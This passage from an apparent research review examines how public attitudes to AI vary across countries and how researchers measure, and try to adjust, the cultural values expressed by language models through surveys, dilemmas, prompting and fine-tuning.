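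These attitudes also change faster than values do. In 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos polled in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to think that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2026, New Zealand edition). A designer who had treated a country's enthusiasm in 2025 as a lasting national trait would already have to revise the product.

Wealth may explain much of the contrast between regions. Lippert found that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, and *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that the expectation of job losses is too. But rich countries also differ from each other. YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* reports that 33–36% of people in the United States, Australia, Britain and Canada worried about AI's effect on their future careers,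 compared with 21–28% in western Europe.

Familiarity with AI is harder to rule out. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* cites Pew's 2025 poll, in which about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Gallup is now polling people in more than 140 countries, and Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, expect to find many who have heard of AI but never used it. These people's answers will reflect what they have heard about AI, while regular users' answers will also reflect what it has done for them.

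Questions about particular uses of AI help a designer more than questions about AI in general. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports answers to such questions from a 2024 survey of 29 countries by the International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration of research institutes. Overall, 57% of adults were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half with having an operation performed by a robot. Americans were more uneasy than average about the car but close to average about the operation. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable with both. People in the Philippines were the most concerned about both, and about AI taking jobs. Japan and South Korea are much richer than the Philippines, but wealth cannot be the whole explanation, since Americans are also rich and were more uneasy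 than average about the car.

Differences between countries accounted for only 5–7% of the variation in these attitudes. Someone who guessed which of two people was more comfortable, knowing only which country each came from, would be right about 64% of the time if the countries were chosen as in the earlier example on tradition. The larger shares in the study by Ge and colleagues come from just three groups, which they chose because earlier research suggested the groups would differ.

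Even precise answers to these questions are of limited use to designers. They help a hospital predict how many patients will refuse a robot surgeon, but they don't show whether the patients who accept want the robot to explain each step, defer to the family or keep quiet.

### What people call unsafe

Developers train and test models on human ratings, including judgements of whether an output is safe. If most raters come from a few countries, their sense of what is harmful becomes the standard for everyone. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tried to measure how much this matters. They screened 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from.

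They assigned each rater to a cultural zone on the Inglehart–Welzel map, usually by country of birth or residence. They then tested whether knowing the zone improved predictions of the ratings after accounting for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. It did in six of the eight datasets.

The improvement was mostly small. In five of the six, the zone explained between 1% and 7% of the remaining differences between raters. In the sixth it explained 19%, but raters from each culture judged a different set of images, so the images may account for part of the gap. PRISM, the dataset of conversations described earlier, has a similar problem because each person rated a different conversation.

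Groups of countries that differ little on average can still disagree about particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items qualified. One was an angry comment that the Roman Catholic Church was taking decades to wise up. All five raters from traditional countries high in self-expression thought it harmful, but none of the eight from secular countries high in self-expression did.

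Some of that 10% is probably chance, because the groups were often tiny. If 40% of people in every quadrant would call an item unsafe, five raters from one quadrant would still produce a majority for "unsafe" 32% of the time, which could make the item look culturally sensitive. The method partly allows for small groups, but its threshold was only "more likely than not". With a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%.

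Income could also contribute. Only one of the eight datasets recorded socio-economic status, and the analysis did not adjust for it. Raters' experience with language models is a less likely explanation in PRISM, where Saakyan and colleagues adjusted for it.

Saakyan and colleagues describe the culturally sensitive items as unsafe content that a less diverse group of raters would miss. In doing so, they side with whichever group objects. A filter that removed everything any quadrant disliked would delete the complaint about the Church and much other criticism of religion. Diverse raters can alert a company to a disagreement, but the company still has to decide whether the objection is about harm or about an unwelcome opinion.

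AI cannot yet take over the rating. The four language models that Saakyan and colleagues tested did not reliably predict each quadrant's judgements. Models trained for the purpose were better at identifying items on which the quadrants might disagree, which people could then check first.

### How people treat machines

Paid experiments avoid the doubt about whether people mean what they say. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play a game once for money, against either another person or an AI, and compared the results with those of 604 Americans from an earlier study.

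In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then share the gains, so that each gets 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each earns more by defecting if the other cooperates, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same position had. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

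| Game and country | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |

American participants were much more willing to exploit a trusting AI than a trusting person. They had expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person, so they were not exploiting it to protect themselves. Japanese participants treated the two more alike, and those who exploited the AI reported more guilt than Americans who did so, averaging 2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

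The data from Karpus and colleagues suggest that this kind of exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States, though clearly only in the Trust game. They write that it is absent in Japan, which goes further than their data. Japanese second players cooperated less with the AI than with people in the Trust game. The difference was not statistically significant, but with both games combined, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of the size it found in Japan.

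National wealth is unlikely to explain the difference, since both countries are rich and the stakes were similar. Familiarity with AI might explain it, but the experiment did not measure that. The data also date from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, when few participants would have talked with a capable AI. The AI's points were worth nothing to anyone, and people might treat a delivery robot differently if they knew that its owner would lose money.

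Karpus and colleagues cite a study in which people in China thought it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles in traffic than vehicles with human drivers. In this respect, Chinese people seem to differ from the Japanese, even though Ge and colleagues found that they want a connection with AI. Wanting a connection with an AI in the home apparently does not guarantee treating one well on the road.

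### Whether tailoring helps users

None of these studies gave some people an application fitted to their country's values and others an unfitted one, then measured which served them better. The studies therefore don't show that people benefit from getting what they prefer, even if the preferences are real. A student who wants a warm, emotional tutor might enjoy the lessons more but learn less. A lonely user might choose an AI that needs their care, then neglect their friends to look after it.

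A trial would have to test each version of an AI application in each country. For example, a company could give some Chinese and some American students a warm AI tutor, give the others a plain one, and compare their exam marks at the end of the year.

| Average mark | Warm tutor | Plain tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese students | 74 | 66 |
| American students | 71 | 68 |

The Chinese students gain 8 marks from the warm tutor and the Americans only 3, but both do better with it, so the company should offer it everywhere. A trial run only in China would show that the "Chinese" version works, but not that it works for everyone.

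The right outcome to measure depends on the application. For a health assistant, it might be whether patients keep to their treatment, and for an assistant advising the eldest child with the job offer abroad, whether they still stand by their decision a year later. Satisfaction right after the conversation is a poor substitute because flattery raises it too.

The trial should also include a group of users who choose the assistant's style themselves. If they do at least as well as users given their country's default, the company can let its users choose.

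## Whose values language models express, and how this is measured

A company that wants to fit an assistant to a country first needs to know which values the assistant already expresses. Researchers usually give the model a survey written for people and compare its answers with those of respondents in each country. This method is cheap and produces a neat ranking of countries by how similar their answers are to the model's, but the ranking depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity and phrase the questions.

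### From answers to a distance

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Choose questions that people in many countries have answered. A common source is GlobalOpinionQA, described in *SimBench* (2025), which has 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's global surveys.
2. Put each question to the model with the same answer options, and tell it to reply with an option and nothing else.
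3. Repeat this many times. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.
4. Count how often the model picks each option. These shares are its distribution of answers.
5. Compute the distance between this distribution and each country's, average it over the questions, and rank the countries from nearest to farthest.

A simple measure for step 5 is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose 40% of people in a country choose option 1, 30% option 2, 20% option 3 and 10% option 4. A model that always picks option 1 gives the country's most common answer, but its distance from the country is (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.60. A model that answers at random picks each option 25% of the time, so its distance is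 (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.20.

Other measures give a different closest match. Researchers can compare average answers, or use the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match.

| Model | Names the commonest answer | Gap between averages | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
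| Always picks option 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Always picks option 2 | No | 0 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Picks at random | A quarter of the time | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The same thing happens with real answers. On the duty to care for parents, a model that always chose "agree", the most common German answer, would be farther from the German respondents (a distance of 0.63) than the Chinese respondents are (0.52).

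The right measure depends on what the model is for. If it stands in for an opinion poll, it should reproduce the whole distribution of answers. But if it advises someone, such as an eldest child with a job offer, it has to say something definite, so a company may care more about whether most people in the country would accept that advice.

A model's answers can also be close to a country's because they are bland. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were very close together, near the middle of the scale. Such answers are never very far from anyone's, so the study also checked how far a model's answers for each country departed from the global average.

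### The first studies and the Western result

The best-known early study is "Which Humans?", by Mohammad Atari and colleagues at Harvard. They treated ChatGPT as one more country in the World Values Survey and compared its answers with the national averages of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Its answers were closest to those of Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, according to an interview with Atari in MacAndrew (2026), *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*

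Tao and colleagues (2024) asked five GPT models ten of the survey questions used to place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, including questions on happiness, trust, God, abortion and national pride. They converted the models' answers into positions on the map using the same formula as for countries. The models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

*Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) reused this method and describes its prompts, which tell the model that it is "an average human being", a "typical human being" or similar, so the models were describing an imaginary person. This is hard to avoid. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that some of the questions are about a respondent's life more than their values, and a model has no happiness or history of signing petitions to report. The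 result shows what kind of person a model describes when the prompt names no country, but it may not show what the model would advise.

Small cues, such as an assigned occupation, also change the values a model expresses. Eren and colleagues had five newer models answer as people in 234 occupations. Most answers stayed in the Western part of the map, but answers given as auditors and insurance underwriters moved towards the Confucian countries.

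### Nearest does not mean near

The finding that models express Western values has broadly held up on newer models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure with twelve models, including four from China and one trained for Arabic. The ten models they could place on the map all fell on the self-expression side. They were widely scattered on the traditional–secular axis, so only the self-expression half of the usual "Western" description was consistent across models.

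One country will always rank closest to a model, even if the model resembles none of the countries compared. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten basic values. They scored about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on the same values, then compared the distributions using a version of the Wasserstein distance. Most of the models were farther from their nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other (0.484).

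About 92% of the gap came from where the models' answers were centred. Eleven of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues examined more closely also gave less varied answers than any country's population. Most leading models came closest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, and about one in ten respondents were of this type.

Some of this distance may come from differences in how the models and people were tested. The models answered in 625 scenarios that varied factors such as economic pressure and risk to the community, while people answered in an ordinary interview. Even so, a company should not conclude from Germany's place at the top of the list that its model has German values.

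### An audit with personal dilemmas

Because users ask assistants for advice more often than for survey answers, the audit by Jeripity Venkata described earlier used ten personal dilemmas. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for ten countries and compared each piece of advice with a World Values Survey result for the user's country.

On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist, by 0.43 points.

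These gaps are unreliable because the audit seems to have used the wrong survey questions. The table compares the audit's labels with the questions that have the same numbers in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Audit's label | Dilemmas | What the survey question asks |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Leaving a degree the parents chose; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor | Confidence in the government |
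| Divorce | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Gender | A woman's career after marriage | Confidence in universities |
| Obedience | Eldest child abroad; reporting a relative | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Religion | Therapy against the family's wishes; a religious event or a career opportunity | Importance of religion |

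Only the last label fits. Unless the numbers in the audit are misprints, it used people's views of male executives to assess the advice given to the eldest child, even though the survey has a question about the duty to care for parents.

Another problem is that the conversion to a scale from 1 to 5 has probably exaggerated the differences between countries. The audit gives Germany exactly 5 on "obedience" and describes 5 as the end of the question's own scale. A score of 5 on that scale would require every German interviewed to have disagreed strongly that men make better executives.

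The Nigerian figure has its own flaw because a third of the Nigerian tests used English prompts that named no country, which gave the models no indication that the user was Nigerian.

Jeripity Venkata concludes from the Japanese result that models have learned an outdated stereotype of Japan. The result persists without the three dilemmas about marriage and women's work, but five of the seven remaining dilemmas depend on the questions about government and male executives. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) provide better support in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* They used Hofstede's scores and also found that models gave more collectivist advice for Japan than for the United States, although the two countries score about the same on individualism. This similarity depends on the edition of the scores, because theirs gives the United States 60 for individualism,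 while the study of AI readiness described earlier used 91.

The scores for the advice itself are more informative than the gaps because they do not depend on the survey. The American baseline, with no country named, averaged 4.23. Advice for India averaged about 3, and advice for every other country averaged at least 3.5, whatever the language and whether or not the prompt named the country. One of the two AI judges also scored how far the advice stressed personal autonomy, and the average was about 4.6 out of 5. By these judges' standards, the three models' advice favours the individual, though much less so for Indians. The audit can't show whether the advice is too individualist for the people who would receive it. To find out, researchers would have to ask people in Nigeria or India to judge it.

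### An audit of robots that must choose

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested whether models change their moral priorities from country to country. They adapted the Moral Machine's car-crash dilemmas into choices about whom a robot should help first. A robot in a care home might have to choose between three distressed residents and one, a hospital robot between a chief executive and a homeless patient, and a companion robot between a child and a grandparent.

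Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, made 57,600 such choices in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. Ng and Kasneci then checked whether the models' preferences put the countries in the same order as the Moral Machine's players had. American players, for example, preferred much more strongly than Japanese players to save the larger group, so a model should help the larger group more often in the American version than in the Japanese one.

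The researchers scored each pair of countries as 1 if the model had the order right, −1 if it had the order reversed and 0 for a tie. The average of these scores, known as Kendall's tau, was 0.086, so the models hardly followed the players' order, partly because they often made the same choice every time. GPT-4o mostly helped the larger group in all four countries. It was also inconsistent about status. It often put the homeless patient ahead of the chief executive every time, but put a celebrity ahead of an ordinary traveller when a robot was rebooking tickets.

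Ng and Kasneci report that the models followed the players' order well in about 31% of the English and Spanish cases but only 18% of the Chinese and Japanese ones. Part of this difference is an artifact of the scoring. A model that always helps the larger group in English is scored as following American preferences if it does so a little less often in Japanese, even if it would have made the same choice in English for any country.

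The weaknesses of the Moral Machine data discussed earlier also make it unclear whether a robot should pass this test. For example, a robot that ignored status everywhere would not follow the players' order, but it would still do what most of them wanted when they could choose equal treatment. Ng and Kasneci treat the scores as a description of preferences and do not imply that robots should obey them.

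### How much the answers depend on the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) pose the main challenge to all this work in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the presentation. They reversed the order of the options, such as "very important" to "not at all important", and varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text.

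The changes in presentation often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' average answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Khan and colleagues had set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, so chance can account for only a small part of the movement. Two studies that listed the options in different orders could therefore place the same model near different countries.

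The same problem affected tasks that did not mention values. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which they preferred. The preferences changed when the models had to give reasons first, and in some cases when the prompt called them career coaches instead of hiring managers.

#### Forced choices

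Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Their test made the model choose between two groups each time. Khan and colleagues later repeated the comparison for eleven countries on a scale with no neutral point, and again found a ranking. When they added "no preference" to the scale, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Bigman and Gray found much the same when they asked people about self-driving cars. The neutral answer is better evidence of how the model will respond when a user asks whose life matters more. The forced-choice answer could still matter if somebody uses the model to allocate scarce medicine, where it has to choose.

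#### Noise compared with what?

For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise in the model's answers, from chance and from rewording the prompt, with the differences between the twelve models. The noise was larger in 42% of cases. A friendlier or more combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries, but moved another by only 0.1.

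The 42% shows that researchers often cannot tell one model from another, which is a reason to distrust rankings of models. It does not mean that the Western result is noise. If all twelve models gave the same Western answer, the differences between them would be close to zero, and even a little noise would exceed them.

Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two models on the map because the models refused to answer some of the questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did not rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, the model trained for Arabic, did not answer the question on national pride. Questions on such subjects separate countries most clearly, but developers often train models to avoid them, so surveys may become less useful as that training improves.

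#### What better testing can fix

People's answers also depend on wording. In a pilot for *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lankan values, many respondents said that "political freedom" was not very important, but supported it more strongly when a question described a situation. The researchers suspected that the term was unfamiliar. If so, a model that matched the direct answers would understate how much respondents valued political freedom.

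Pollsters deal with such effects by varying the order of the options and testing the wording, and researchers can do the same with models. Khan and colleagues recommend publishing a study's plan in advance, and Nguyen and Ahmad want every position on the map to be reported with its margin of error. These steps would stop researchers from choosing, even unconsciously, the wording that gives the most striking result.

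But stable answers can still be wrong. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for every option instead of writing text. They asked it 288,000 times to answer as either a Saudi or an American. Its answers were almost perfectly repeatable, and the Saudi and American answers differed in broadly the right direction. But on long-term orientation, one of Hofstede's dimensions, the difference was the reverse of the one in his scores.

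### Whether survey answers predict advice

A survey of a model is useful to a developer mainly if it predicts what the model will tell users. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, study, relationships and ethics. For each post, AI models wrote possible actions that expressed different Schwartz values. Ten leading models then chose among the actions, four at a time, and separately filled in a Schwartz questionnaire.

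The values a model endorsed in the questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind the actions it chose. A model that rated tradition low, for instance, might still pick traditional actions fairly often. Someone who audits a model with a questionnaire alone will therefore learn little about its advice. The correlation was not much higher, at 0.41, for 47 Americans who did both tasks.

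The task may explain part of the mismatch. In many situations one action is more sensible than the others, whatever value it expresses. That would lead every model, and most people, to make the same choices, and weaken the link between those choices and the questionnaire answers.

Scenarios do have one clear advantage, which is that their scores are less sensitive to wording. When Huang and colleagues reworded the prompts, the questionnaire scores varied by about 9% and the scenario scores by 2.5%. Other researchers are also turning to scenarios. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) presents models with situations and converts their choices back to the World Values Survey's scales, so the models can still be compared with countries.

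Models can also distinguish individualist countries from collectivist ones without consistently using the distinction in their advice. Kharchenko and colleagues found this when they had five models give advice for 36 countries, with instructions to pick a side. One question was whether to take a medicine that protects the family but makes the user ill. When the prompt named the country, the correlation between a country's individualism score and the share of individualist advice ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across the models. The models could sort countries into the two groups better than these figures suggest.

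### Models from different countries and in different languages

In the Reddit scenarios, five American and five Chinese models, including GPT-4o, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, ranked the ten values almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. This suggests that models do not simply absorb the values of their makers' countries. Some pairs of American participants differed far more than the models did, with correlations as low as −0.79.

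Zhang and colleagues did find large differences between models. Two models can rank values in the same order but differ greatly in how strongly they express them, which a correlation ignores. The differences did not follow the developer's nationality. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model were about equally far from the average person in the World Values Survey (0.95 and 0.92), while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was much farther (1.51) and the Chinese model Hunyuan 7B much nearer (0.41). Successive versions of the same model also differed. A government buying a model should not expect to learn much about its values from where its developer is based.

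The effect of language varies from model to model. Atari and colleagues translated their questions into Spanish for newer models and got much the same results as in English. Jeripity Venkata's audit included prompts that named the country, both in English and in the local language. The local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, by about 0.14 points each. The effect on GPT-5.4 was not statistically significant. The audit used Google Translate to translate the prompts, so differences in tone may account for shifts this small.

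Kharchenko and colleagues found larger differences between models. When prompts used a country's language without naming the country, the advice from GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched countries' individualism scores about as well as when prompts named the country, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.45. The correlation was about 0.05 for Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and slightly negative for Cohere's Command R+.

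Asseri and Asseri varied the language of the survey questions separately from the language used to describe the imaginary respondent. Measured in the direction of Hofstede's scores, the difference between JEV's answers as a Saudi and as an American was 87% of the expected size in English but only 62% in Arabic, mainly because of the language of the questions. Testing JEV in English would therefore have overestimated how much its answers change for a Saudi user who writes in Arabic.

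## Whether a model can be given a country's values

If a developer finds that an assistant's advice is too individualist for most of its users in Jordan, the simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, and the most demanding is to retrain the model with rewards for following Jordanian norms. Most methods can move a model's survey answers closer to a country's, though none does so reliably. There is much less evidence that they improve the model's advice, and training on survey answers tends to produce a model whose answers no longer reflect the disagreements among a country's people.

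### Naming the country in the prompt

Cultural prompting tells a model to answer as a person from a named country would. It needs no local data, costs almost nothing and works on models that the developer cannot retrain. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that in a study by Tao and colleagues, which placed GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, cultural prompting brought the later models' answers closer to the values of 71–81% of countries. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested it with six countries and found that seven of eight models moved closer to the six overall, although the results for France were worse than expected.

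The wording of the prompt makes a large difference. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four leading models. They did this for 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and French in Canada, and asked each question in four ways:

- in the local language, with no country named;
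- after the sentence "I am from Jordan";
- with the instruction to answer as if the model were from Jordan;
- with a request to predict how someone from Jordan would answer.

They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the model's answer and the answers of people interviewed in that language and country. The first column of figures gives the approximate gap when the model answered the plain question in English. The other columns show how much each prompt narrowed that gap; a minus sign means the gap widened.

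| Model | Gap in plain English | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and less for the others. Gemini also gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the prediction questions, often because it refused.

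These scores make the prompts look somewhat weaker than they are. Each model gave one answer per question, and one answer can never match a population whose members disagree. On the duty to care for parents, for example, even the best single answer would leave a gap of 0.26 from the German respondents.

A prediction is also the wrong thing to give most users. Of the three country prompts, the one in which the user mentions their country is closest to ordinary use, and it had the smallest effect on every model. A model can evidently contain a fair amount of information about what Jordanians think and use little of it when a Jordanian asks for its view. That may be fine, because someone who says "I am from Jordan" has not asked for the average Jordanian's opinion.

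The prompts helped most with countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, whose views differ sharply from those of English-speaking countries. They helped little with Britain, Canada and the United States, and the prediction prompt moved Qwen away from all three. The models did best on religion and worst on democracy and trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust in institutions than Indians report, and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. The models seem to have learned more about the contrasts that outsiders often mention than about how people see their own institutions.

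Giving a model more detail about the imaginary person does not reliably help. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), adding this detail brought Qwen and OLMo closer to people's answers but moved GPT, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek further away. All the models matched people's judgements about norms more closely than their personal choices. This is a serious weakness in the case of the eldest child with the job offer abroad, since plenty of people who accept the duty to stay would still take the job.

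Developers can also have software search for the best prompt wording. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this approach, including on countries that the search had not used. The optimized prompts could improve the average match, but they failed for some countries, and the gains depended on the model.

### The local language and local models

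In the test by Wedgwood and colleagues, prompting in the local language had almost no effect by itself, and three of the four models gave answers slightly further from those of the language's speakers. A language is a weak clue to a country because several countries can share it. The test's Arabic prompts covered Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and its Spanish prompts covered Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a larger study, with 64 countries and eight languages, that found a modest benefit from matching the language to the country.

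The content of a model's training text may matter more than the language it is written in. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment in which Jinnai trained one model on English text that reflected Japanese moral norms and another on Japanese text that reflected Western ones. The model trained on English text matched Japanese morality better.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models built for particular languages: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None predicted local answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini. With the prediction prompt, Jais's answers moved slightly further from those of Arabic-speaking respondents, while the answers of all four large models moved closer. The local models are far smaller, so this result doesn't show that local training is useless. But a ministry that bought a model made for its own language could get worse predictions of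 its citizens' views than a foreign model would give.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples. The developer needs suitable data and access to the model's internal numbers, called weights. To save money, researchers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter.

Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this on two open models, Bielik from Poland and Alibaba's Qwen3 from China. They described 63 imaginary respondents, or personas, by sex, age, education and country (the United States, China or Slovakia). They asked each model 100 times per persona how important God was in that person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared the answers with those of similar people in the World Values Survey. Qwen3 did worst on the Chinese personas, usually answering 7 or 8, although 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1.

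They then trained an adapter for each model on the five personas it had matched worst, all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. The training examples were the most common answers such people gave to about 200 questions on other subjects, such as politics and work. Training took less than 15 minutes. The table shows how the distance between each model's answers about God and those of real people changed after training.

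| Personas | Bielik, trained on five American personas | Qwen, trained on five Chinese personas |
|---|---|---|
| The five in training | 16.8% closer | 13.9% farther |
| Others from the same country | 6.3% farther | 27.6% farther |
| Slovak | 10.4% closer | 1.6% farther |
| From the third country | 50.2% farther (Chinese) | 13.5% closer (American) |

The training data contained no questions about religion, so Czolgowski and Iyasele take Bielik's improvement as a sign that it learned something general about these Americans. Two of their other results make this doubtful. The remaining American personas did not improve on average, and Qwen's adapter seems to have raised the model's rating of God's importance even though its training data came from secular Chinese respondents. Perhaps this kind of training just pushes answers up the scale, which would bring them closer to those of religious Americans.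 The study used only one test question, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The results do show that an average can hide losses for one group. Across all the personas outside the training data, Bielik's average change was small and not statistically significant, because gains for Slovak personas offset much of the losses for Chinese ones. Bielik's five worst matches were all American personas before training and all Chinese personas afterwards, and four of those five Chinese personas were over 65.

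In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether adapters trained on survey answers learn anything specific to a culture. They trained one adapter for each of ten cultures, such as Korean and Turkish, and had each one judge whether texts from every culture were offensive. If the Korean adapter had learned Korean values, it should have judged the Korean texts better than the other adapters did. The adapters for Llama 3.1 showed no clear advantage on their own cultures, scoring 0.76 on a measure that equals 1 when every adapter is the best at its own culture.

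The training reduced the share of unusable answers from 21% to 11% for the chat version of Llama, so some of what looks like cultural learning may be practice in following instructions. Adding descriptions of everyday situations and their norms raised the measure to 0.89. Such descriptions give a model a better idea of what to do at a particular family dinner than a survey answer such as "family is very important".

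#### A Sri Lankan data set

*LKValues*, the Sri Lankan project mentioned earlier, surveyed 205 people online about 51 values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. It used GPT-5-Mini to find these values in Sri Lankan news articles and turn the articles into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports a value. It then translated the situations into Sinhala and fine-tuned three open models on most of them, along with 50,000 general instruction-following examples in Sinhala.

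Each of the test's 1,000 items had two statements, and the model had to say which was justifiable. The table shows the share of correct answers in English and Sinhala together.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 61% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 65% | 74% |
| Aya Expanse, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 57% |

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen improved most in Sinhala, from 49% to 80%. But 18% of its answers were unusable before training and none were afterwards, so part of the gain came from learning to answer in the required format. The general Sinhala examples may also have helped, but the researchers report no version trained on those alone. Google's Gemma 4, a larger model with no Sri Lankan training, scored 95%.

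The test also measures little that is distinctive to Sri Lanka. People almost everywhere recognize most of the 40 values, such as politeness and compassion, and mentioning Sri Lanka in the prompt made little difference. The results are good evidence that a small model can get better at questions about values in Sinhala, but weaker evidence that it took on Sri Lankan values in particular.

### Training on local feedback and on norms

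Fine-tuning can also use local people's preferences between a model's answers. In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) collected such preferences from annotators of diverse cultures and tested models on 11 cultures, defined by language. In the result they highlight, a Mistral model's share of culturally harmful answers fell from 72% to 3%.

The training had a large effect on a narrow skill. Many of the test questions were provocations, including one that asked how Bengalis exploit the poor. The model learned to stop insulting Bengalis, which it could do without learning how Bengali families make decisions such as who looks after a grandmother.

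The most elaborate method rewards a model for following norms. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CultureRL*, used it with nine countries and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers chose 62 World Values Survey questions on which the prevailing answer differs between countries, and sorted them into eight themes, such as religion and gender roles.
2. They turned each country's most common answer into a statement. One for Iraq is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.
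3. During training, the model answers a question several times. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each answer with the country's statements on the closest theme. An answer scores +1 if it supports a statement, −1 if it contradicts any of them, and 0 if it is evasive or off the subject.
4. The training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

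The table shows average results for the nine countries. The first test compares the model's answers with the World Values Survey (100 is a perfect match), the second measures the model's distance from Hofstede's scores, and the third rates out of 100 how well it detects offensive or biased text in the local language.

| Version of the model | Match with survey | Distance from Hofstede's scores (lower is better) | Detecting offensive text |
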